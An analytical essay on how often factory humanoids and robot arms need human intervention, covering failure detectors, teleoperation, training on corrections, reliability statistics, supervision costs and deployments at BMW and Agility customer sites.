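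The detectors described above would do worse in such a job. In one comparison, FLOAT wrongly flagged about 9% of successful attempts at pouring marbles and 18% at hanging a mug, which would mean roughly 90 and 170 false alarms per 1,000 cycles. The more sensitive version from Karli and colleagues averaged 0.7 requests per successful attempt, or about 700 per 1,000 cycles, although a single cycle may include several requests. The less sensitive version would make about 120. Researchers tested these detectors on policies that failed often, so a false alarm mattered less than it would on a production line.

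How sensitive a detector should be depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed failure. Suppose a more sensitive setting would catch 99% of failures but wrongly flag 6% of good cycles. In the 1,000-cycle example, it would add about 40 false alarms and catch 0.9 more failures on average. If dismissing a false alarm takes half a minute, the extra alarms would take up 20 minutes, so the change is worthwhile only if a missed failure is worse than losing about 22 minutes. That is probably true of a crooked part that reaches a welding station, but probably not of a tote on the floor that the next worker will see anyway.

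A second automatic check before anyone is called can also reduce false alarms. If a second camera dismisses 80% of the false alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of the real ones, the 29 alarms fall to about 13, of which 8 or 9 are real. This works only if the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

The software can also learn when an alert is worthwhile. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained an alert policy on records of whether past interventions had helped and how well the robot had progressed alone. The policy reduced unnecessary alerts, improved the team's efficiency, and helped novices without making experts worse. The robots were navigating rather than handling parts, but the idea should carry over. For example, an alert about a hot motor that only needs ten minutes to cool is of little use, because a supervisor can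 do little about it.

### Five kinds of human action

Interventions differ greatly in effort, and most of the difference comes from whether someone has to go to the robot.

| Action | Example | Possible from a distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a step or choose an option | The robot can't tell which of two similar parts to pick | Yes |
| Reset and retry | The software has lost track of the current step | Yes, if cameras or sensors show that the area is clear |
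| Clear a jam by hand | A tote is wedged against a rail | No |
| Teleoperate briefly | The gripper keeps missing a handle | Yes, with a good connection and a clear view |
| Lift and restart a fallen robot | The robot slipped and can't get up | No |

A person can choose between options in a few seconds, so it makes sense for the robot to offer a choice first. The robot in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) starts by asking the person to clarify the task, and requests hands-on help only if none of the movements it could generate would work. On a task with a cup, its intervention rate was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 0.16 when disagreement between several copies of the policy triggered the request. These rates measure human effort and count each question as one step, so they can't be compared with counts of how often a person had to act. Easy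 approvals also carry a risk, because someone who has approved fifty correct suggestions may not read the next one.

Clearing a jam may take less than a minute, but getting to the robot safely and restarting it can take several minutes. Lifting a fallen robot is the most demanding job. The average humanoid weighs 66 kilograms, which is too heavy for one person to lift safely, and the 129-kilogram Digit 5 will probably need a hoist.

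Agility Robotics offers remote monitoring, support and maintenance of its Digit robot through Arc. Displays on the robot's front and back also show its battery level and network connection, so an attendant on the floor can tell a flat battery from a lost connection before calling a technician.

### Remote control

Teleoperation is the most useful remote action and the hardest to do well, because the operator sees a delayed picture and the robot responds to commands after a further delay. If the total delay is 0.3 seconds, a hand moving at 20 centimetres per second travels 6 centimetres, enough to knock over a neighbouring part before the operator sees the problem. To keep the error under 5 millimetres, the tolerance for sheet metal at BMW, the hand must move at less than 17 millimetres per second. Operators cope by moving a little, waiting for the picture to catch up and moving again, so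 even a simple correction is slow.

The network inside a factory need not add much delay. Jiang and colleagues cite less than 5 milliseconds for a well-engineered wireless network. A remote centre in another city adds more delay because the signal has farther to travel, and cameras, video compression and screens add delay wherever the operator is. Irregular delay is worse than steady delay, because the operator can't learn to allow for it.

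A humanoid also has to keep its balance while the operator waits. Nguyen, Le and colleagues explain in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) that a late control update can make a walking humanoid fall. Remote operators should therefore send targets, such as where to put the hands, and leave the legs to the robot's own controller. If the connection drops, the robot should go into a safe hold and wait.

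A remote operator's limited view is often a bigger problem than the delay. A camera on the robot's head can't show a part once the hands cover it, and a flat picture makes depth hard to judge. The operator usually can't feel whether a part is sliding or stuck. Someone crouching behind the robot may not appear on any screen, so a remote restart needs a locked gate or sensors that confirm the area is clear.

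*ROVE* (2026), from the Chinese company XPENG and three universities, shows that taking over a humanoid is awkward. A supervisor watches the robot and pauses it when failure seems likely. A second person, in a motion-capture system that copies human movements to the robot, looks through a virtual-reality headset and matches the robot's pose as closely as possible. The supervisor then hands over control, and a filter smooths out sudden jumps in the joints. Each correction therefore takes two people, which is acceptable in a laboratory but would be expensive on a shift. Even skilled operators often hesitate or pull the hands back before they make progress. The robot had no wrist cameras or touch sensors, and the team has not yet tried the method while the robot walks.

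### How corrections become training data

Every intervention leaves a record, and these records can show whether the robot is getting worse. *ROBOGATE* (2026) recommends tracking the success rate over the last 100 cycles, with a warning after a fall of 5% and a critical alarm after 10%. For a robot that normally succeeds 99% of the time, the warning would come at about six failures. A rise from one failure to three per 100 cycles would triple the supervisor's work but might not trigger a warning for hundreds of cycles, so a job the robot already does reliably needs a longer window and a tighter limit.

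The records can also improve the policy, because a correction shows how to recover from a mistake the robot actually makes. Training data made up only of good demonstrations contains few examples of the situations that follow the policy's own mistakes. Suppose a task has 100 steps and the robot has a 1% chance of going wrong at each one. On average, it spends about one step off course if it recovers immediately and about 37 if it never recovers.

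The standard method for training a robot on human corrections is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot works under its current policy, a person takes over when it goes wrong, and the software adds the corrections to the earlier data and retrains the policy. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites clothes-folding experiments in which more ordinary demonstrations helped less and less, while corrections of the policy's own failures continued to help.

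The recording has to distinguish the person's movements from the robot's. The system in *Training in Deployment* (2026) labels every action as human or policy, trains the policy while the robot works, and installs updates only between attempts. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) saves complete attempts, including the parts the robot did alone, and trains a new policy from scratch after each round. Its operators adjust the policy's movement through virtual-reality controllers, which is easier than performing the whole task. Corrections are scarce compared with everything else the robot does, and according to *FlowDAgger* (2026), training on them alone makes a policy fit a handful of situations too closely.

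### ARMADA and Sirius

Ordinary DAgger needs someone to watch the robot all the time. The ARMADA system of Yu and colleagues removes most of the watching. Several robots work at once, and FLOAT monitors each of them. When it detects a failure, the robot joins a queue, and the software assigns an idle operator to the robot that has waited longest.

Before the operator takes over, the robot may rewind, moving its arm back to an earlier position. This is useful when, for example, the robot has tipped over a cup of marbles and no arm movement will finish the task. The software finds the latest moment at which the FLOAT index was no more than 20% of its current value and returns the arm to its position at that moment, while a person puts the marbles back. The operator then demonstrates the rest of the task from a situation that the policy might encounter again.

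The researchers tested ARMADA on robot arms, not humanoids, in four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They started with 50 demonstrations per task. In each of three rounds, they used 30 attempts to set the alarm threshold and another 30 to test the detector and collect data. They retrained the policy between rounds. FLOAT's accuracy, the average of how often it recognised failures and how often it left good attempts alone, was nearly 95% across the tasks. In the more detailed comparison, it was 95% for the marbles but only 80% for the mug.

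The researchers compared ARMADA with Sirius, an earlier method that requires a person to watch full time and gives human corrections extra weight in training. ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points on average, more than four times the gain with Sirius. Its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA began with more human intervention because of the rewinding, so its larger drop doesn't show that it needed less help than Sirius at the end. The rates are percentages, so they can't be converted into a mean time between interventions.

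Gains were noticeably smaller in a test without rewinding, suggesting that much of the benefit comes from better corrections, not just from better alarms. In a separate experiment, three robot arms folded towels in different surroundings for 20 minutes per round. This produced more than twice as much correction data as one arm did in the same time, and the resulting policy improved steadily in a setting that was not in its training data.

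ARMADA still needs people to restore the scene after a failure, which is why Yu and colleagues call rewinding a temporary solution. In a factory, an attendant would have to pick up spilled parts, so an operator at a screen couldn't run the system alone.

### Corrections on a humanoid

Human corrections are harder to use on a humanoid because they are of lower quality. *ROVE* tested this on XPENG's IRON robot, which put bread into a toaster and erased writing from a whiteboard. A policy trained to imitate every human movement was hesitant and did worse on both tasks than one trained only on the original demonstrations.

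To solve this, the team divided each attempt into the robot's own work, the operator's clumsy adjustment and the useful recovery. A second network estimates how close each situation is to success, partly from videos of people doing the task, and training favours the movements that bring the robot closer. Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster.

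These are large improvements, but each whiteboard result comes from 20 attempts, so the true success rate after training could be between about 56% and 94% (at 95% confidence). A robot that fails one cycle in five is also far from ready for production. Still, the experiment is the best evidence here that corrections can help a humanoid, and it shows that a factory can't just record whatever its supervisors do and train on all of it.

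### Is supervision only a training phase?

Robot makers could argue that humanoids will need human supervision only until they have learned from enough corrections, and fleet experiments give this some support. In AgiBot's *SOP* (2026), a fleet sends experience and corrections to a central computer, which returns updated policies. The paper reports useful improvement within hours and gains almost proportional to the number of robots. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots trained one policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries, and reached an average success rate of 95%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses up to 96 robots to study how far shared experience can improve a policy without additional expert corrections. If that approach works well, people may have to give fewer demonstrations while the robots keep learning.

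A 95% success rate would still mean 20 failures in a 400-cycle day. Corrections may also be unable to fix some of the remaining errors. After training with ARMADA, the arms still failed when they misjudged how far a mug had turned or how deep the gripper was on a cup. If a robot can't detect such differences, better demonstrations won't help, but a better camera might.

New work also brings new errors. Suppose a robot needs 40 interventions a week, each monthly round of training removes 60% of the errors behind them, and new parts and other changes add 3 to the weekly number each month. The number falls to 19 after one month, about 11 after two and 7 after three, and eventually levels off at 3/0.6, or 5 a week. Without such changes, handling errors would fall towards zero, and only wear, falls and similar physical faults would remain. A more general policy might handle more new parts correctly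 from the start, which would lower the plateau.

Much of the work of setting up supervision has to be repeated for each new task. To use FLOAT as its developers did, a factory would have to record 50 demonstrations and then have someone judge 30 attempts before it could trust the alarms. The claim is therefore more plausible for constant watching than for supervision as a whole. As training removes the common errors, the remaining calls will be less frequent and more unusual, and the people who answer them will have had less practice.

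## How much reliability a repetitive job demands

Figure's robots did a job at BMW that had an 84-second cycle. A robot that keeps up this pace for a 10-hour shift completes about 428 cycles, so even a 99% success rate per cycle would mean about four faults a shift.

| Success per cycle | Faulty cycles per shift | Average gap between faults |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 4 | 2.3 hours |
| 99.9% | about 0.4 | 2.3 shifts |
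| 99.99% | about 0.04 | 23 shifts |

In Tech Briefs' *From Simulation to Shop Floor*, Agility's Pras Velagapudi says manufacturers and logistics companies often regard 99% success as failure, because frequent interventions undermine the return on investment. He wants "multiple nines" from a robot that repeats its task thousands of times per shift. At 5,000 cycles in a ten-hour shift, 99% success would mean a fault every 12 minutes. A faster job would need a higher success rate to keep faults from becoming more frequent.

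Researchers usually work with much lower targets. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, from Siemens, required 70% success before moving on to the next round of data collection. *ROBOGATE* proposes tests that a policy should pass before deployment, including at least 92% successful grasps and no more than 3% drops. Over 428 cycles, a robot that barely passed would miss about 34 grasps and drop about 13 parts. Such thresholds can screen out bad policies, but they are far too lenient for unattended production.

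Each extra nine of reliability is hard to get. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a policy that roughly halved its failures at folding laundry and making espresso by learning from its own practice on real robots. Going from 99% to 99.99% would take almost seven such halvings. High reliability is harder to reach on long jobs because every step has to succeed. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of 50 independent steps that each succeed 98% of the time, which leaves only a 36% chance of completing the whole sequence. A six-step pick-and-place cycle needs about 99.98% success at each step to reach 99.9% overall.

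### Measures of reliability

Five measures are in common use, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Success per cycle | good cycles / attempted cycles | how much help each failure needs |
| Interventions per shift | count of interventions | how long each one takes |
| Mean time between interventions | hours of operation / interventions | how much work the robot did in those hours |
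| Share of time under human control | time a person spends directing or handling the robot / hours of operation | time the robot spends waiting for someone |
| Availability | uptime / (uptime + repair time) | the quality of the work and the number of breakdowns |

Suppose a robot works for 38 hours in a week and is under repair for 2, which gives an availability of 95%. The repair time could come from one worn hand that took two hours to replace, or from 20 jams that took six minutes each. The jams would disrupt a supervisor's week far more. Availability can also be high when the robot performs badly. *Physical AI* describes a robot that stays powered for a whole shift while a person repeatedly rescues the samples it is handling. The formula also leaves out charging, which is neither work nor repair, and Digit's battery lasts about four hours.

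The mean time between interventions depends on which hours count as operation. If a robot needs 20 one-minute resets in an hour, the mean is 3 minutes when reset time is included and 2 minutes when it is excluded. The difference hardly matters for a robot that needs help twice a week.

### The same success rate, different amounts of help

A faulty cycle becomes an intervention only if the robot can't put it right alone. If N is the number of cycles in a shift, p the success rate and h the share of faults that need a person, then

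interventions per shift = N·(1 − p)·h.

Two robots that both succeed in 99% of 428 cycles a shift can need very different amounts of help. One mostly misses grasps and recovers from nine faults in ten by trying again, so it needs a person about once every 23 hours. The other wedges parts into a fixture and needs help with every fault, which happens every 2.3 hours. At five minutes each, those faults take 21 minutes of an attendant's time per shift.

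Retries only help if the next attempt has a fair chance of success. If a robot succeeds 99% of the time and its failures are independent, one retry raises its success rate to 99.99%. But if it fails because a bag is lying flat against the wall of the bin, the retry will probably fail too.

Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, tested this with a small home-built arm that moved a cube from a table to a tray and back. Under one rule, the arm kept trying unless the cube was out of reach. Under the other, it also called a person after two failures in a row. With this retry limit, the arm needed twice as many interventions per success and saved no robot time. Stopping may not have helped because placing attempts made straight after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13, about the same rate as placing attempts overall (28 out of 47). The doubling is weak evidence against the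 limit, since the comparison covers only 51 minutes of robot time and most of the extra human time came from cubes the arm had knocked out of reach, which needed a person under both rules. Before setting a retry limit for a factory job, it would be worth checking whether attempts after a failure succeed less often than usual.

Failed attempts also take longer. In an earlier session with the same arm, successful attempts took 18 to 40 seconds, while most failures ran to the time limit of about 48 seconds. Failures took up 56% of the arm's working time.

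### The continuous-run test

The hour-long test in *Habilis-β*, described earlier, measures tasks per hour and mean time between interventions, counting each timeout or abort as an intervention.

A timeout ends the attempt even if the robot is still moving. A robot that picks the wrong number of objects can still succeed if it notices and corrects the mistake in time. To keep the task from becoming impossible, staff shuffle the objects in the bins after five interventions in a row, and refill a bin that is less than 10% full if the robot has failed three times in a row.

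Tommoro Robotics also ran the test in simulation, on three tasks with a different two-armed robot. The table shows those results beside the success rates on the real humanoid:

| Policy | Training data | Success, real robot | Success, simulation | Tasks per hour, simulation | Mean time between interventions, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | separate demonstrations | 19.6% | 47.8% | 121 | 31 seconds |
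| π0.5 | continuous demonstrations and play | 67.5% | 69.3% | 207 | 50 seconds |
| GR00T N1.5 | separate demonstrations | 33.0% | 0.5% | 1 | 20 seconds |
| GR00T N1.5 | continuous demonstrations and play | 57.7% | 2.1% | 5 | 21 seconds |
| Habilis-β | continuous demonstrations and play | — | 76.8% | 251 | 72 seconds |
| Habilis-β | the same, sped up | 82.7% | 78.5% | 573 | 39 seconds |

Two of the simulated tasks had a time limit of 15 seconds and the third had a limit of 30, so a robot that never moved would average 20 seconds between interventions. GR00T's times of 20 and 21 seconds are therefore about the worst possible result.

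The faster version of Habilis-β needs help nearly twice as often per hour as the slower one, but slightly less often per finished task. Every failed cycle counts as an intervention here, so the success rates imply roughly 27 interventions per 100 finished tasks for the fast version and 30 for the slow one. A factory that needs a fixed number of parts a day would prefer the fast version, but a supervisor who is already fully occupied might prefer the slow one.

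An hour is also too short to rank policies that perform similarly. The best policy on the real robot had 26 interventions, so its true mean time between interventions could be anywhere from about 95 seconds to three and a half minutes (at 95% confidence). The better version of π0.5 had 38. If the two policies needed help equally often, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six. The difference in output, 124 tasks against 79, is much more convincing.

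### What a run without failures proves

A robot that works for a long time without a failure has clearly shown something, but less than most people would guess. Suppose failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% limit is the rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T.

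A run of T hours without a failure supports only the claim that the mean time between failures is above about T/3. For a clean run of 100 hours, that means above about 33 hours, or at most one failure every three or four shifts on average. The same bound applies to any long public run, including Figure's livestream.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, use a version of this rule that counts miles instead of hours, and it works equally well for cycles. If R is the chance of getting through one cycle without a fault, then n clean cycles give a confidence of

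C = 1 − Rⁿ.

A robot that takes 84 seconds per cycle completes about 4,290 cycles in 100 hours. If it has no faults in that time, this is evidence that its success rate is at least 99.93%. Similar evidence for a rate of 99.99% requires about 30,000 cycles without a fault, or 70 shifts.

The result also depends on the confidence level. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations* notes that people often use the 50% level for a single best estimate, and warns that it means little more than a coin toss. At that level, 100 hours without a failure give a mean time between failures of 144 hours, more than four times the 95% figure. A buyer comparing two robots should check that both makers used the same level.

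This method would take far too long to verify safety targets. One robot running day and night would need 342 years to accumulate the 3 million failure-free hours required to support performance level d. A robot that exactly met the target would have only a 5% chance of passing this test, and would need to be nearly 30 times better to have a 90% chance. Kalra and Paddock found the same difficulty with self-driving cars, which would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

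Kalra and Paddock point out that a machine becomes harder to assess as it gets better. They calculate that measuring a failure rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures. On the BMW cycle, a robot with a 99% success rate would fail that many times in about 22 shifts, while one with a 99.99% success rate would take about 2,240 shifts, or nearly nine years at 250 shifts a year. A fleet of 20 such robots could reach 96 failures in less than six months.

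All these figures assume a constant failure rate. The US National Academies argue that this is often unrealistic for a system with many parts, because replacing one broken part leaves the others just as worn. The failure rate can then rise with age, so 100 failure-free hours on a new robot are little evidence of how reliable it will be in its second year.

### How good results can mislead

Short demonstrations are the most obvious problem because they give imprecise estimates of reliability. *Physical AI* calculates that after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be about 14%, which would mean 60 faults a shift on the BMW job. *RoboLab* (2026) estimates that a 90% success rate measured over ten trials is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 real trials to measure a rate to within 10 points. It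 also quotes a warning from the Toyota Research Institute that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

Small numbers of trials also make it hard to tell which of two policies is better. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives an example in which one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 attempts at a pancake task and another in 11 of 17. There is still an 11% chance that the second policy is better.

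A change in conditions can matter more than the number of trials. Telrandhe and Sharma's policy for placing the cube succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials when a person set the cube down by hand before each one, but in only 28 out of 47 in continuous operation. If its true success rate in the hand-set trials had been 60%, it would have had less than a 1% chance of succeeding in all ten, so the conditions must have made a difference. The arm's starting position alone could make the policy fail. It failed five times out of five when each attempt began wherever the last one had ended, and it recovered when the arm returned to a fixed pose first. In the Siemens trials, staff removed each bag after its attempt, whether or not the robot had packed it, so a failed bag could not get in the way of the next one.

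Accurate figures can mislead when they are selective. A robot that succeeds in 90% of cycles has a 12% chance of completing 20 in a row without a failure, but a company that films ten 20-cycle runs has a 73% chance of getting at least one with no failures. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) points out that speed figures covering only completed jobs can favour a policy that finishes the easy ones, so it also reports failed, timed-out and unfinished jobs in its simulated factory. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a test of robot handling under industrial constraints, distinguishes opportunities from good parts. A conveyor that presents a part every 4 seconds offers 900 opportunities an hour, but a robot that handles 80% of them correctly produces 720 good parts.

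*Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026) describes a recent eight-hour shift in which two Xiaomi humanoids sorted parts with no reported malfunctions. The company declined to say how many parts the robots sorted. If the report is complete, those 16 robot-hours support a mean time between malfunctions above about 5 hours, but they don't measure the robots' productivity. Neely advises buyers to ask for a log of how often the robot stops, what it does then and who notices.

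### Rare errors and cheap errors

An average success rate counts all failures equally, regardless of what they cost. Suppose one robot succeeds 99% of the time and each fault costs 50 cents to fix, while another succeeds 99.99% of the time but each fault damages a $2,000 fixture. Faults would cost about $2 a shift for the first robot and $86 for the second.

Neely gives another example of a good total that obscures a serious failure. In November 2026, six AgiBot humanoids worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store and together handled 1,730 distinct tasks. One of them couldn't get around a full rubbish bin and walked out of the store. In a list of tasks, that might appear as one failure among hundreds, but a robot that wanders off is a much bigger problem than a badly stocked shelf.

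Safety is the extreme case. In their survey of long-horizon tasks, Kim and colleagues warn against treating task success as direct evidence of safety, since a robot can complete its task and still behave dangerously. It might load every part correctly while swinging its elbow through a space where someone could be standing.

People also make mistakes, and a worker who loads 428 sets of parts in a shift will probably fumble some of them. Most of these fumbles are never recorded, because the worker notices and fixes them in a second or two. It is therefore fairer to compare robots and people by the faults that reach the next station and the time others spend on them than to compare a robot's 99% with a perfect worker. Robots may still do worse on these measures, because they fix fewer of their own mistakes.

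Some jobs can tolerate many errors if the errors do little harm and are easy to see and quick to fix. If a robot on a sorting loop misses a parcel, the parcel can come round again. At 95% success, the robot would miss about 21 parcels in 428 attempts, and none of those misses would need a person to step in. Loading parts into a welding fixture does require several nines of reliability, but not every repetitive job does.

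### When supervision cancels the saving

The extra cost of supervising a robot for an hour is roughly

S = w·s + i·(w·m + d),

where w is the hourly cost of an attendant, s the share of the attendant's time spent watching the robot, i the number of interventions per hour, m the hours of work each one takes, and d the cost of the delay to everyone else. The robot saves money only if S is less than the difference between the cost of the worker it replaces and the cost of the robot itself.

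Suppose a worker costs $28 an hour, with the $20 wage at the Schaeffler plant plus an assumed $8 in taxes and benefits. Suppose also that a robot doing the same amount of work costs $15 an hour, which is within Agility's range. That leaves $13 an hour to pay for supervision. If an attendant on the same pay watches one robot all day, the company loses $15 an hour even if the robot never fails. If the attendant watches two robots, the company still loses $1 an hour on each.

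Now suppose the attendant does other useful work and comes only when called. Each intervention takes 5 minutes of the attendant's time, which costs $2.33. It also stops the line for 4 minutes and idles ten workers, which costs another $18.67. If every fault needs a person, the BMW cycle gives these results:

| Success per cycle | Interventions per hour | Supervision cost per robot-hour | Saving left |
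|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.86 | $18 | −$5 |
| 99% | 0.43 | $9 | $4 |
| 99.9% | 0.04 | $0.90 | $12.10 |

The saving disappears at about 98.6% success, or one intervention every 1.6 hours. At 99%, supervision takes up more than two thirds of the saving, so Velagapudi's view of 99% looks about right for this line. A robot that cost $20 an hour would lose money at that rate of success.

Most of that cost comes from the idle workers. If a small stock of finished parts keeps the line running during each stop, supervision at 99% success costs only $1 an hour. At 90% it would cost $10 and take 21 minutes of an attendant's time, but the robot would still save $3 an hour. At the rate of Tommoro's best run, 26 one-minute resets an hour would cost about $12 and leave almost no savings. An attendant who has to come every two minutes can't do much else, so the company would have to pay for the whole hour.

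## What working deployments have shown

A factory can't work out the cost of supervising a humanoid without knowing how often the robot needs help while working. None of the factory and warehouse announcements discussed below includes that number, but they do include hours, parts and shift lengths. Simple arithmetic on these figures is more informative than the headline totals.

### Sheet metal at BMW

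The best-documented case is Figure AI's Figure 02 robot, which worked in the body shop of BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, in 2025. It took sheet-metal parts from a container and placed three of them on a fixture, where robot arms welded them together. Workers normally do this loading by hand.

Robot makers and plant operators can describe the same work very differently, as Fortune (2025) found. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet of robots" was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. BMW's spokesperson, Steve Wilson, said that only one robot worked there at any time, and that it was practising outside production hours. The robot moved to live production in about March, but it still worked alone and did only one task. BMW wouldn't comment on the discrepancy, and Adcock did not answer Fortune's questions. BMW's account is probably more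 reliable, since the company had less to gain from exaggerating.

Figure reports that its robot ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months, handled more than 90,000 parts and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars. BMW Group gives the same totals but puts the period at ten months. Both describe ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. At that rate, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of work, so the robot probably spent the rest of the period practising or working shorter shifts.

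The totals also give the robot's average speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, or one for each car. Over 1,250 hours, that is 24 cycles an hour, or one every 150 seconds. The job required one every 84 seconds, or about 43 an hour. The robot therefore completed roughly 56% of the cycles possible at the required pace, or about 240 in an average shift instead of 428.

The robot wasn't necessarily slow. The line may not have needed a set of parts every 84 seconds, and the hours may include practice with parts that nobody counted. The robot may also have stood still while someone dealt with a fault. The published totals don't distinguish between these causes.

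The robot had 37 of the 84 seconds to load the parts after the fixture's door opened. This is probably the harder limit to meet, because the welding arms can't start until the parts are in. A robot that fumbles while fetching a part may be able to make up the time during the other 47 seconds, but a retry at the fixture delays the weld.

Figure set three targets for the job:

- a cycle time of 84 seconds, including the 37 seconds for loading
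- all three parts correctly placed in more than 99% of cycles per shift
- no interventions during a shift

Its report doesn't say how often the robot met any of them.

One misplaced part makes the whole cycle a failure, so to meet the placement target the robot has to place each of the three parts correctly about 99.7% of the time, assuming errors on the parts are independent. A robot that only just met the target would still have had about 300 faulty cycles out of 30,000. To need no interventions, it would have had to correct practically all of them itself.

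Figure counts an intervention only when a person must pause or reset the robot. If a worker straightened a crooked part without stopping the robot, the count might not include it, so even a published total could understate the human work.

People presumably did intervene, because Figure wrote in its report that "every intervention logged" helped shape its next robot. The published totals are compatible with one intervention per shift, which would mean 125 interventions an average of 10 hours apart, and with one per hour, which would mean 1,250. With the costs assumed in the earlier example, the saving disappears at one intervention every 1.6 hours, so the robot would save money at the first rate and lose money at the second.

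Figure also estimates that the robot took more than 1.2 million steps and covered more than 200 miles (320 kilometres). That is about 40 steps per cycle, averaging about 27 centimetres each, which suggests that the robot made many small adjustments in front of the racks and the fixture. Neither company says whether the robot ever fell or how often its forearm failed.

BMW says it chose the body shop because it was already highly automated and its employees were used to new technology. Automated transport robots already delivered almost all the material, and the welding fixture stood inside a contained workcell. BMW found it essential to involve its specialists in IT, occupational safety, production management and logistics early. The move from the laboratory to production then went faster than BMW had expected. BMW doesn't say how long a person takes to do the same job or how many people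 stood by while the robot did it. A plant with less automation and less experienced staff might well have needed more help.

### BMW's two newer trials

Figure's next robot has a harder job at the same plant. BMW Group (2026) announced in June that Figure 03 would start work on sequencing, which means putting parts in the order assembly workers will need them. The parts arrive unsorted in large containers, and the robot places them in a trolley. A transport robot or an automated train then takes the trolley to the line. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* describes Figure 03 as the first humanoid in a logistics job at any BMW plant.

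Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* explains why the robot can't rely on a fixed series of movements. Parts may be shifted, turned or partly hidden in the container, and the carts and bins aren't always in the same place. The robot also has to hold a part in both hands while stepping and shifting its weight, and to pull a heavy metal cart.

Sequencing errors may be harder to notice than loading errors. A worker can see a crooked piece of sheet metal at the fixture, but if the robot swaps two similar parts, each still sits neatly in a slot. A camera that checks only whether every slot is full would not detect the swap, and an assembly worker might be the first to find it.

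Neither announcement gives a speed, a success rate or a number of interventions. Figure calls the work a first demonstration, and BMW says that development is continuing at the plant and at Figure, so the work is better described as a trial than as routine production. The announcements also don't mention another robot taking over the sheet-metal job, and Figure has taken Figure 02 back to retire it, so people may be loading those parts again.

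BMW's plant in Leipzig, Germany, is testing AEON, a humanoid from Hexagon Robotics. Its two legs end in wheels, so it can roll across a flat floor and step when necessary, according to The Robot Report's *BMW Group deploys Figure 03 humanoid after tests with previous version* (2026). It is 1.65 metres tall, weighs 60 kilograms and moves at up to 2.5 metres per second. BMW ran a first test in December 2025 and planned a second from April 2026 and a pilot phase from that summer, in battery assembly and component manufacturing.

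Hexagon's president, Arnaud Robert, describes one of the jobs in the interview *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026). AEON carries a spoiler from one production line to another, about 100 feet (30 metres) away. At top speed the trip would take 12 seconds, though a robot carrying a car part would probably go slower. According to the interview, the two measures that matter most to Hexagon are cycle time and human intervention. Both are among the three that Figure chose, which suggests that the makers know what a customer needs to ask. BMW announced the Leipzig pilot before its main phase had begun, and the announcement contains no results.

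### Digit at GXO, Schaeffler and Toyota

Agility Robotics has more operating experience than Figure, but it has published even less detail about individual sites. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Agility's Digit robot had recently started its first real job, at a Georgia warehouse for the clothing brand Spanx. GXO runs the site and pays for the robots monthly. Digit has lifted totes onto conveyors and stacked them on the floor.

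By 20 November 2025, Digit had moved more than 100,000 totes there, according to Agility Robotics. Over 16 months, that averages about 290 totes per working day. A single robot that took a minute per tote could move that many in just under five hours. The average probably understates the later pace, since such projects tend to start slowly. Agility doesn't say how many robots shared the work, so outsiders can't calculate the output per robot.

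The total of 100,000 totes is weak evidence of reliability, though Agility cites it to show reliable throughput. It would include about 1,000 faults at a 99% success rate, but only about 10 at 99.99%. Agility's announcement doesn't give the uptime, success rate or number of interventions, or describe what GXO's staff do when a tote gets stuck.

At Schaeffler's plant in South Carolina, an Agility contractor watches Digit carry baskets from a press to a conveyor. The walk to the conveyor takes one minute. If the walk back takes as long, Digit moves about 240 baskets, or 2.7 tonnes, in its eight hours of work.

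Having someone watch the robot throughout the shift may be reasonable at a first site, where the maker wants to learn from every fault. But if Agility pays the contractor, the $10 to $25 an hour it quotes for the robot may leave out a large part of the cost. *Humanoid Robots Work Factory Floors* reports that neither company would say how many Digits were in use. Schaeffler plans to have hundreds in its American and European plants by 2030, and it could hardly afford a full-time attendant for each.

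Toyota's Canadian subsidiary signed a rental agreement for Agility Robotics' Digit robots in February 2026, after a pilot. The subsidiary's president, Tim Hollander, says the company chose Digit after evaluating a number of robots (Agility Robotics, 2026). His statement is useful because it comes from an operator that compared the alternatives, although it appears in the maker's press release. Agility calls the pilot successful without saying what counted as success, and it describes the work only as support for manufacturing, supply-chain and logistics operations. Komo's *Humanoid Robotics*, a weaker source, puts the order at seven robots.

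Agility reports more than 65,000 operating hours across all its sites, about 52 times Figure's total at BMW. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* repeats the company's claim that these hours show safe and reliable operation. The hours show that customers have kept the robots running for a long time, but they don't measure how often people intervened. A mean time between interventions of 10 hours would imply about 6,500 interventions, and a mean of 10 minutes would imply about 390,000.

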